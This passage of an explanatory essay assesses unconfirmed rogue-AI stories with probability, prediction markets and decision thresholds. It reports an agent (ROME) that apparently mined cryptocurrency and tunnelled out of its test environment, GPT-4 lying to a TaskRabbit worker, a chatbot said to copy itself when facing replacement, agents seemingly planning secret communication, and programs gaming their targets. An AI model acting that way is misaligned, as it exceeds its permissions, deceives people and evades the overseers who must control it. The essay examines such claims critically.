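| Did it really mine? | Yes, using computing power meant for training | It set out to simulate a miner, to create a suspicious process to investigate |
| Did it get outside its test environment? | Yes | No |
| How did the team find out? | Firewall alerts, which the team first took for an ordinary security problem | Safety monitoring caught it immediately |
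| How often did it happen? | On and off, over several runs | The follow-up describes one occasion |

The first row changes the story most. If a model had to investigate a suspicious process and created one so that it had something to find, it acted foolishly and without authorisation, but it was not trying to get money. The follow-up, if accurate, also makes the intruder and the dishonest employee less likely explanations. A reader who had concluded that the mining was real but that an employee was behind it would have made the mistake Mowshowitz described after the drone story, of finding a flaw and trusting everything else.

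It isn't clear that either account should replace the other. The company had a reason to calm people down, and it might have been describing only one of several episodes. Outside investigators examined the logs after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but none are known to have done so here. "Alibaba-affiliated researchers reported" is therefore still accurate, while "confirmed" is accurate only for the claim that a model did something like mining without being asked.

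### Did an AI write the passage?

The prose also drew suspicion. Someone at Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the paper through its detector. The detector classified most of the paper as human-written but the passage about the mining as AI-written.

One forum reader dismissed the result, saying that such detectors are notoriously unreliable because some sentences could come from a person or a machine. He wrote a paragraph by hand and got the detector to flag it. Another reader noticed that this paragraph opened with a stock phrase that chatbots use about themselves, so the detector had good reason to flag it. The second reader added that the forum itself relied on Pangram, and that he had thought the passage sounded machine-written before he heard about the test.

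He was probably right about the detector. This should lower belief in the mining, but probably only slightly, because many researchers let an AI polish or draft their English, whatever they have to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the paper's account a 70% chance of being accurate, and that teams use AI to write up 50% of accurate accounts and 60% of garbled or invented ones. The likelihood ratio is then 50 to 60, and learning that the team used AI lowers the probability from 70% to about 66%.

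AI drafting matters more for the wording. Forum readers spent a long time interpreting the word "instrumental", which could mean either that the agent mined to achieve a goal or that the mining was a by-product of using tools. One of them asked Claude, which set out both readings and guessed that the vagueness was deliberate. But if an AI wrote the sentence and a tired researcher approved it, there may be no intention behind the word.

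### Two markets with different default answers

Forum users also turned to Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. A prediction market pays out on YES or NO when its creator resolves it. Traders read its price as a probability, so a YES price of 70% means they collectively give YES a 70% chance. The reader who objected to "confirmed" pointed to the site, where traders were somewhat sceptical.

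But the market he had in mind would resolve YES by default, unless significant evidence emerged before 2028 that the AI had not done it. It could also resolve YES if a trusted third party validated the story. The creator, who had promised not to bet, would decide unclear cases. The objecting reader therefore set up a second market that would resolve YES only if significant evidence emerged in favour of the story.

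Let p be the probability that the story is true, c the chance that significant evidence will confirm it if it is true, and d the chance that significant evidence will refute it if it is false. If evidence never points the wrong way, the two prices should be:

first market = 1 − (1 − p) × d

second market = p × c

Neither price equals p unless evidence is certain to appear. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, a true story has a 15% chance of being confirmed in time and a false one has a 25% chance of being refuted.

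| Probability that the story is true | First market (YES by default) | Second market (YES only with evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 3% |
| 60% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 13.5% |

The same traders, with the same 60% belief in the story, could produce both prices in the middle row. Someone who saw only the first market would think they were nearly certain of the story, while the second market alone would suggest they had dismissed it. The 81-point gap between the prices is the probability that no significant evidence appears either way.

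The conversion from price to belief depends heavily on c and d. If a false story had only a 12% chance of being exposed, a price of 90% in the first market would match a belief of about 17%. Even strong scepticism may therefore lower the price in that market only a little. With d at 25%, the price could not fall below 75% even if every trader was sure the story was false, so a lower price would mean that traders put the chance of exposure above 25%.

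A single market with three outcomes would be more informative. In the same example, traders would price "confirmed" at 9%, "refuted" at 10% and "still unsettled" at 81%, so nobody could mistake a lack of news for an answer. Traders would still have to account for false stories being easier to settle than true ones in this example.

Ambiguous resolution criteria are a separate problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power", which included being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, being stuck in a lift for half an hour could count. Such edge cases are bound to arise when thousands of markets settle each month, and the follow-up on ROME could easily become one. Its statement that the agent had only simulated a miner removes most of what alarmed people, but someone could still cite it as evidence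 that the AI was responsible, and the market might then resolve YES.

### What fact-checkers and incident databases let in

Fact-checkers investigate whether claims that are already spreading are true, as Full Fact and PolitiFact did with the drone story. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies many such organisations, requires its members to disclose their sources and correct their own mistakes openly. Incident databases start with harm rather than a claim, and their editors want to collect cases that engineers and regulators can learn from, so they need a rule for what counts as a case.

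The AI Incident Database is the best-known database of its kind. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces it to Sean McGregor, who wanted AI developers to learn from failures as the aviation industry does. Members of the public submit reports, mostly from news outlets and trade media, and editors review them. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the database counts a case as an incident if an AI system is "implicated" in causing harm or nearly causing it. This standard requires less than proof, which suits a database meant to catch problems early, but an entry should therefore not count as a finding of guilt.

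The drone story would fail this criterion even if the Air Force had run the simulation, because a simulated operator cannot be harmed. Anyone who concluded that such tests never go wrong because the database has no event like the one Hamilton described would be misusing it.

The database handles changing stories sensibly. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that it groups several reports under each numbered incident because people often disagree about what happened. The founders deliberately gave incidents no titles, since descriptions change as more information emerges and participants would struggle to agree on a title. A headline like "freed itself and started secretly mining" would have been hard to retract. However, the number of reports under an incident is a poor guide to its truth, because more sensational incidents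 attract more coverage.

Editors still have to make difficult decisions about what counts as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats this as the foundational question of the work. It is also becoming a legal question, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Its entry on ROME, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated, which presents the mining as something the researchers discovered. The reason given below it for classifying the case as an incident is also AI-generated. That text cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, service outages, and toys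 that told children explicit things, but it never mentions ROME or mining. The software seems to have assessed an article about several AI stories and attached the result to the wrong one.

The label may still be right, since using a company's computers without permission is a kind of harm. But the stated reason doesn't support it, and a researcher counting the monitor's incidents would include this one. The same system can work properly, as in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), where a coding agent wiped a company's data and caused a 30-hour outage, and the stated reason matches the event. The monitor carries a warning not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD, but that warning is easily left out when someone puts the total in a chart.

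### Questions to ask about a rogue-AI story

The paper omitted the task given to ROME, and the same kind of omission has misled people about better documented events. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told a story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In his account, GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari took this as proof that AI can already manipulate people.

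Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also communicated with the worker on its behalf and reminded the model of its task when it lost track. OpenAI's own published account left out these instructions, so Harari had not made anything up. GPT-4 did invent the eyesight problem, which the essay concedes is perhaps a little scary. The transcripts support a much smaller story, in which a model told a convenient lie during a task people had set for it.

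Debunkers also make mistakes. Four days after publishing the essay, the magazine corrected its description of how the researchers had guided GPT-4. The essay also challenged Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced. It cited transcripts from Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which people had ordered a chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. But Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph from Anthropic about its Claude 4 models, so the essay may have used records of a different test to correct him.

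Gwern advises readers of selected anecdotes to demand original sources and to look at trends and averages. These cases suggest some more specific questions:

- What did people tell the system to do, and what did they give it to do it with?
- Which steps did people carry out themselves?
- Does the original source describe an action, or also a motive? If there is a motive, what is the evidence for it?
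- Who has seen the logs, apart from the people telling the story?
- How many similar runs ended without trouble?
- Has anyone corrected the story, or the correction?

Hamilton's drone story fails the fourth question because there were no logs. The ROME paper partly answers the third question but not the first or the fifth. The break-in at Hugging Face does well on nearly all the questions. Andrew Yang's story of a polluted internet has no original source that anyone can consult.

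### The network that learned the weather

Some stories persist even when people fail to confirm them. For more than thirty years, lecturers and textbook writers have told one about the US Army and a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. In a common version, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half the photographs, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

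Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original study and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the story as told is false. He found writers citing one another, but the citations always led back to a fairly recent retelling. The versions differ on nearly everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. Some versions put them in sunshine and others under cloud, while in one the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. A 2002 lecture at Rice University described robot tanks in the Gulf War that did nothing on bright days and fired wildly on hazy ones. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

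Other people had searched before him. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered a well-known collection of military images as a possible source, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992. Readers in the forum thread *machine learning and unintended consequences* found a 1998 version that already included the caveat that the story "might be apocryphal".

The tank story most likely began as a question from the audience at a talk. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall developed a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 once hearing a talk about such a system in Los Angeles. He had stood up and said the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. Gwern thinks listeners repeated this clever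 objection until they were describing the possible flaw as a real one. Later tellers then had to invent how the researchers discovered it, which would explain why the endings differ so much.

Kanal and Randall had little chance to object. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the funding then went to another group. Their published work suggests that Fredkin's worry did not apply, because their image processing removed overall brightness.

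Gwern's case is strong, but it rests partly on the absence of records. He reasons that a real failure would have left some trace after half a century, such as a declassified report. Secrecy makes missing records weaker evidence than they would be for a university project. The contradictions between versions of the story are better evidence, because people who retell a real study usually keep some shared details that can be traced back to it.

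The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did the most to establish the story's modern form. He called it a "legend" in a 1992 article with his brother Stuart, but in his book of the same year he told it in nearly the same words and omitted the word "legend". A widely used computing textbook later stated as fact that the military had carried out the project.

A real experiment can lose its context in the same way. In 2017 a writer warned about a network that told wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the picture. But its makers had deliberately trained it badly to test whether people could spot the fault using a tool that explains a program's decisions.

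### Should people keep telling it?

Gwern wants people to stop telling the tank story. He accepts that a network can learn the wrong thing from a badly chosen set of pictures, but thinks the story makes the problem seem more common and more severe than it is. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training images, which makes brightness a poor shortcut. They often start from networks trained on over a million varied pictures. They can also check which part of an image the network is using, and would notice if it ignored the tank.

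He cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained image classifiers on one collection of images and tested them on another. The accuracy of a program for recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%, a serious loss but far from the total failure in the legend. He argues that if such failures were common, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a fiction from the 1960s. He would rather they worried about larger risks, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goal.

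Several people who tell the tank story have defended it while admitting that it may be false. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that this "doesn't really matter" because the story illustrates the problem perfectly. David Gerhard called it probably apocryphal in a 2003 technical report but said it described a true difficulty. Yudkowsky, who has told it more than once, called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". On this view, the story is like one of Aesop's fables and doesn't need to be true to be useful. It is short, needs no mathematics, and makes students suspicious of perfect scores.

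A fable's talking animals show that it is fiction, but the tank story has no such sign. It names a real army and gives the number of photographs, so listeners will take it for history unless the teller warns them otherwise, and the next teller may leave the warning out. Dreyfus included the warning in an article but omitted it from a later book.

A warning can also advertise the thing it warns against, as Doctorow argued in Pluralistic about the drone story. Quanta Magazine similarly complains that AI companies' frightening reports about their own models make those models sound impressive. This objection does not apply to the tank story, which describes a machine that could only tell whether it was sunny and so would not attract buyers.

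Gwern's argument is stronger wherever a true example would do the same job. He mentions one, an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. That case is as easy to remember as the tank story, and a sceptical student can look it up. The tank story is harmless if the teller says at the start that it is made up and uses it only to explain how such a mistake could happen. It becomes misleading when a speaker uses it to claim that such mistakes keep happening, because an invented case is not evidence of how often they occur. Fredkin's question would be a good replacement, because it teaches the same lesson and somebody who was there remembers asking it.

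### First-hand accounts of digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution, another field of computing, had similar stories and decided to check them. In digital evolution, programs copy themselves with small changes, and the most successful versions survive to produce the next generation. The results often surprised the researchers. Some programs exploited unnoticed errors in the software, and others met the stated target in a way that defeated its purpose. For years the researchers told one another these stories, which did not fit into ordinary scientific papers.

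In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered such accounts from the people who had run the experiments, and they describe the collection as fact-checked. The stories had previously spread much as the tank legend did, by word of mouth among specialists who enjoyed them. Each account now has a named witness who can say which program was involved and what it was supposed to do, and readers can check later retellings against the original.

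First-hand accounts also have weaknesses. Researchers may remember an old experiment as neater than it was, and they had a reason to offer their best stories. Like Krakovna's list, the collection cannot show how often such surprises occur, and it covers evolved programs rather than the trained systems that H is about. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that a process which selects for a score will sometimes reach it in ways its designers never considered. Someone who wants to make that point when discussing Hamilton's drone can cite one of these accounts and will not have to retract it.

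## When an unconfirmed report justifies action

Whether to act on a story is a separate decision from whether to believe it, because it also depends on the action's downsides and what it might prevent. Someone who hears a smoke detector at breakfast will usually guess that the toast has burnt, but will still go and look. Similarly, the reader in the earlier example who gave the drone story a 19% chance of being true could have had a good reason to act on it, even though he thought it was probably false.

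### A worked example

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the smoke detector to explain why fear, pain and coughing so often occur without any danger. In the simplest case, described in Nesse (2018), *The smoke detector principle*, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever:

probability of a lion > cost of fleeing / cost of being caught

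If an animal burns 100 calories by fleeing and would lose 10,000 in an attack, fleeing is justified when the chance of an attack is at least 1%. An animal that hears many noises at that 1% threshold is right to flee from all of them, even though 99 in 100 will be false alarms.

Few precautions against AI systems give complete protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has a 5% chance of being true and would mean a loss of 100 if true, and that a timely precaution would prevent 80% of that loss. The precaution would then prevent an expected loss of 4 (5% × 80). If taking it causes a loss of 10, this story alone doesn't justify it.

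Now suppose someone can check the system's logs at a cost of 1, and the check reliably shows whether the story is true while there is still time to act. Of 100 such stories, 95 turn out to be false and cost only the check. The other five also lead to the precaution, which costs 10 and saves 80. The average gain is 5% × (80 − 10) − 1, or 2.5, so the check is justified even though the story is too unlikely to justify the precaution without it. The table shows the average gain or loss at other probabilities.

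| Probability that the story is true | Take the precaution now | Check first, then take it only if the story is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.9 | −0.9 |
| 5% | −6.0 | +2.5 |
| 20% | +6.0 | +13.0 |
| 95% | +66.0 | +65.5 |

With these costs, checking is worthwhile once the report has about a 1.4% chance of being true. Above 12.5%, taking the precaution without checking is better than doing nothing, but checking first is better still until the chance reaches 90%. Beyond that, the report is so likely to be true that checking wastes money.

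A slow or unreliable check is worth less. If waiting for the answer halved what the precaution could save, checking would gain only 0.5 if the story had a 5% chance of being true, and at 18% or above it would be better to act at once. If the check confirmed 80% of true stories but also 20% of false ones, checking would result in a small loss at 5%.

### How doctors set their thresholds

Doctors face this problem whenever a patient may have a disease and the tests are imperfect. In the 1970s Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave them a method like the one above. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews it. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above a higher one, and test and follow the result if it is in between.

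One South African study gave clinicians invented cases of patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. If no test was available, the clinicians would treat a stable hospital patient only when tuberculosis was at least about 80% likely. From this the researchers calculated that doctors should use a rapid test when the probability was between about 8% and 97%, and treat without testing above that. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold fell from 80% to 3.4%, because a missed case could quickly be fatal.

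When doctors decide whether to treat, the burden of the treatment matters as much as the danger of the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on the lung.

Doctors usually say they would treat tuberculosis when its probability reaches 20% to 50%, much higher than the 2% to 3% threshold that researchers calculate from the harms of treating and not treating. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to one they allow by not treating. An engineer deciding whether to halt a test because of a rumour may feel the same way, since a needless halt would be his own doing. The formula cannot show whether this extra weight is a mistake, because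 that is partly a moral question.

Checking a report is also only worthwhile if the result could change what somebody does. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes this a condition for running any diagnostic test. By that standard, most people who read about the rogue drone on 1 June 2023 had no practical reason to investigate, because nothing they found would have changed what they did. A journalist about to publish the story did have a reason, as did anyone preparing a similar drone test.

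### Weighing misses against false alarms

Signal detection theory generalises these thresholds. It describes someone who must decide from ambiguous evidence whether something is there. If it is, responding is a correct detection and not responding is a miss. If it isn't, responding is a false alarm and not responding is a correct rejection.

In an example from Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, a commuter looks at the sky and decides whether to drive or cycle to work. Let p be the base rate of rainy days. Let h, m, a and j be the values of a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The average value of any rule she follows is:

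p × [h × P(detection) + m × P(miss)] + (1 − p) × [a × P(false alarm) + j × P(correct rejection)]

This is highest if she drives whenever the likelihood ratio of what she sees is greater than:

(1 − p) / p × (j − a) / (h − m)

The first fraction accounts for how rare rain is, and the second compares how bad a false alarm is with how bad a miss is. In the example, it rains on half of all days, a right choice earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 50. The threshold is therefore 1, so she should drive when rain is more likely than not. If cycling in the rain lost 350 points instead, she should drive once the chance of rain passed 25%.

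The same formula shows how strong a report has to be. Suppose the story in the worked example had a prior of 1%. Taking the precaution loses 10 if the story is false, and skipping it gives up a net saving of 70 if the story is true, so the report needs a likelihood ratio of about 14 to justify the precaution. It needs a ratio of only about 1.4 to justify the check.

Two readers who disagree about how likely a story is can therefore agree that someone should check it. The drone story's probability came out at 19% or 11%, depending on how often people tell catchy false stories. With the stakes of the worked example and no way to check, a reader who put it at 19% would have taken the precaution and a reader who put it at 11% would not, but both would have wanted someone to ring the Air Force base if that was possible.

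Lynn and colleagues note that, as long as signals stay equally ambiguous, people who lower their threshold for acting to reduce misses have to accept more false alarms. Better information can reduce both errors. True stories are easier to tell from false ones when a company keeps good logs and lets outsiders read them, so it is worth setting this up before the next rumour.

### What refutation removes

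If the check lowers the story's probability to 0.1%, the precaution is worth 0.08 instead of 4, and a second check would take more resources than it could save. There is then no longer a reason to act on this incident, however frightening it would have been.

A reason for action that rests on the general claim (H) still holds after the story is refuted. Suppose an air force is considering an independent cut-off for all its trained systems, which would save 60 if H is true and nothing if it is false. In the earlier example, the probability of H was 30% before the drone story, about 36% while the story was unconfirmed, and 29.7% after the refutation. The expected saving was therefore 18, then 21.6, then 17.8. If the cut-off costs 10, it was worth buying at all three points. If it costs 20, it was worth buying only on the Thursday evening, while the story was unconfirmed, and anyone who ordered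 it then should try to cancel on Friday.

So anyone who says "we should do it anyway" after a story is refuted has to accept that the action was worth taking before anyone told the story. Often it was, and the story only reminded people of something they had neglected.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, kept the two reasons apart in early 2026. Screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to show the agents planning to communicate in secret. Stewart investigated three of the most popular screenshots and concluded that one showed a post that had probably never existed. He told Fortune (2026) that people had written or prompted some of the site's content. But he said that agents that can carry out tasks by themselves were "not science fiction", and that companies were making quick progress towards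 much more powerful ones.

### Pascal's mugging

The calculation so far multiplies a probability by a loss, and whoever tells the story can make the loss as large as they like. Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers if refused, killing more people than anyone could write down in ordinary digits. The listener finds this extremely improbable, but the stranger can describe the number in a few symbols, and making the description slightly longer can make the number vastly larger. A listener who lowers a claim's probability only for being complicated to state will end up paying.

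In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

A Pascal's mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers. In Balfour (2021), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, which even everyday acts have some minute chance of affecting. A rumour about AI has the same form if the person telling it says that human extinction is at stake, so any chance at all is enough to justify action.

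One reply is that larger promises are less believable. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's own Pascal, early on, gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100 livres but a much lower chance of paying 20,000. If doubling the promise at least halves the chance that the mugger will keep it, a bigger promise is never worth more. The reply has some force for rumours, because someone inventing a rumour can choose any figure, while a witness is limited to what he saw. But nothing guarantees that the probability will fall fast enough, and Yudkowsky ended his post without an answer that satisfied him.

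*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes ignoring all blackmail, which deals with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's, who makes no threat. It doesn't help with rumours either, because people who pass them on usually aren't threatening to cause the harm. More usefully, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. Someone who wants a company to shut down a system because of a one-in-a-trillion danger should also consider the equally remote dangers of shutting it down.

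The worked example is not a Pascal's mugging, because a 5% chance is not tiny. If the probability fell to one in a quadrillion while the loss stayed at 100, the calculation would recommend doing nothing. The 5% estimate still needs justification, though. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, argues that an initially implausible risk claim should keep a low probability if nobody has provided much evidence for it. The post applies this argument to the claim that AI poses a significant near-term threat to human existence.

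Ignorance does not justify a probability of zero. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticises the argument that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out.

Readers can protect themselves in practice by estimating a story's probability before considering its stakes, and by limiting how much they will do about any unconfirmed story. These habits don't solve the puzzle. Checking the story doesn't solve it either, because if the claimed stakes are vast enough, even the tiny probability left after a failed check will seem to justify acting.

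### Rewarding people who invent stories

If alarming stories reliably get a response, people who want that response will invent some. Stewart examined three Moltbook screenshots, and two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, as Fortune (2026) had also noted earlier. According to Reason (2026), one of the two was a bot's proposal that agents create their own language, and the bot's owner was promoting an app for AI systems to message one another.

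The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, faced the same problem on a larger scale. They offered a bounty for security flaws and received so many worthless AI-written reports that they ended the scheme in January 2026. Their notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith. Like the mugger, the people sending these reports chose the stakes themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, linked the hope of a reward to the fact that "every report is labeled critical", according to the software news site LWN.

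Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten true stories and 40 false ones circulate in a year, so 20% are true. If no check were possible, taking the precaution every time would save money on average, given the costs in the worked example. But if that policy attracts 360 more false stories, only 2.4% are true, and the precaution now loses money on average. It also makes the true stories less useful, because readers can no longer tell them from the false ones. Checking each story is still worthwhile at 2.4%, but there may not be time for 410 checks.

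Rewarding only reports that survive a check, as bounties already do, didn't solve curl's problem, because sending a report takes almost no effort and reading one takes an expert's time. Stenberg also required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

The reports improved in March 2026, after the bounty had ended. But when someone asked Stenberg what he had changed, he said the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved (bagder, 2026). The case is therefore good evidence that rewards attract invented reports, but it does little to show that removing the rewards fixes the problem.

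### Does crying wolf cost credibility?

A false alarm may also make people ignore the next warning. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned people that they would receive painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. He found that each cancellation reduced their trust in the warning. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how Carnation, Washington, had eight false sirens in four years, each signalling that the dam above the town might have failed. The first caused a panicked evacuation. When later sirens sounded, the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find that nobody else was coming.

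False alarms are common in tornado warnings, and studies disagree about whether they make people less likely to heed later ones. Simmons and Sutter compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter. Most residents did not know how often the warnings were wrong.

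People may overstate in surveys how often they take shelter, so the deaths are probably the better guide to behaviour. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter's model missed. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) accepts that warnings prompt less action over time when a hazard has many false alarms, but adds that agencies can limit the scepticism by being open about what happened.

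Missed alarms also reduce trust in warnings. Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had people spend points on protection over ten simulated seasons. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast was for a safe season, because they no longer trusted it. An AI company that plays down an incident risks the same distrust of its later reassurances.

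Critics say that AI safety campaigners have warned about each new generation of models and been wrong each time. Alexander answered this kind of argument on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) with the example of a patient who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. His doctor warns him at 100 mg, 250 mg and 500 mg, and nothing happens. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning that something might happen now isn't proved wrong when it doesn't happen yet.

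The safe doses should still make the doctor a little less sure that the drug is dangerous, even as he becomes more worried about the next dose. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that one of ten rising doses will be the first lethal one, with each equally likely, and 10% sure that all ten are harmless. After three safe doses, he should be 86% sure that the drug is dangerous, but the chance that the next dose kills rises from 9% to 12%. After nine safe doses, that chance is 47%.

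Alexander's defence covers warnings that something could happen as systems become more powerful, but not claims that something has already happened. A man who reports ten rogue drones that never existed has shown that his reports are unreliable, and the growing power of AI doesn't excuse him. People who spread the drone story as news therefore lost some credibility as witnesses, but those who had only said such a thing was possible did not.

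### Who pays, and whether the action can be undone

The worked example put every cost on the person deciding. In practice other people often pay, and some actions are hard to reverse.

| Action | Who bears most of the cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the developer for logs | The developer's staff | Yes, apart from the time spent |
| Warning people who run similar systems | Those who stop work to check | Mostly, if they hear the outcome |
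| Publishing the story | The people it accuses, and readers it misleads | Only in part, because many readers miss corrections |
| Calling for regulation | Companies and the public, if the call succeeds | Slowly, once a law is in force |

Asking for logs requires less evidence than any other response to an unconfirmed report. But a question that takes a minute to send may take a day to answer, and a thousand people asking separately would overwhelm a developer, as bug bounty hunters overwhelmed curl's maintainers. It is better for one competent person to ask and share the answer. The developer also has an interest in the result, so a reply without the logs is weaker evidence than one that includes them.

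Warning people who run similar systems can be justified even when the report is fairly unlikely to be true, as long as they are told how weak the evidence is. If they hear that "one officer has described this and nobody has confirmed it", they can decide for themselves whether that is enough to act on. If they are told the story as fact and waste a day on it, they will trust the next warning less.

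Publishing an unconfirmed report needs more justification than asking about it privately, because a story can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have read it. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, minor problems go straight to a public tracker, but serious ones stay private until a fix is ready. An AI developer could use the same privacy to hide a serious incident, so a reporter or researcher who asks in private should set a date after which they will publish what they know, including any refusal to answer. Early publication is easier to justify when people are in danger now and could protect themselves if warned.

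Regulation affects people who had no part in the rumour, and a bad law can last for years. Someone who calls for a ban should therefore rely on confirmed incidents and on evidence for H, so that the argument still holds if one story turns out to be false. A weaker case can justify requiring companies to keep logs and report serious incidents. This requirement applies the kind of check used in the worked example to a whole industry, and it makes the next unconfirmed report easier to confirm or refute.
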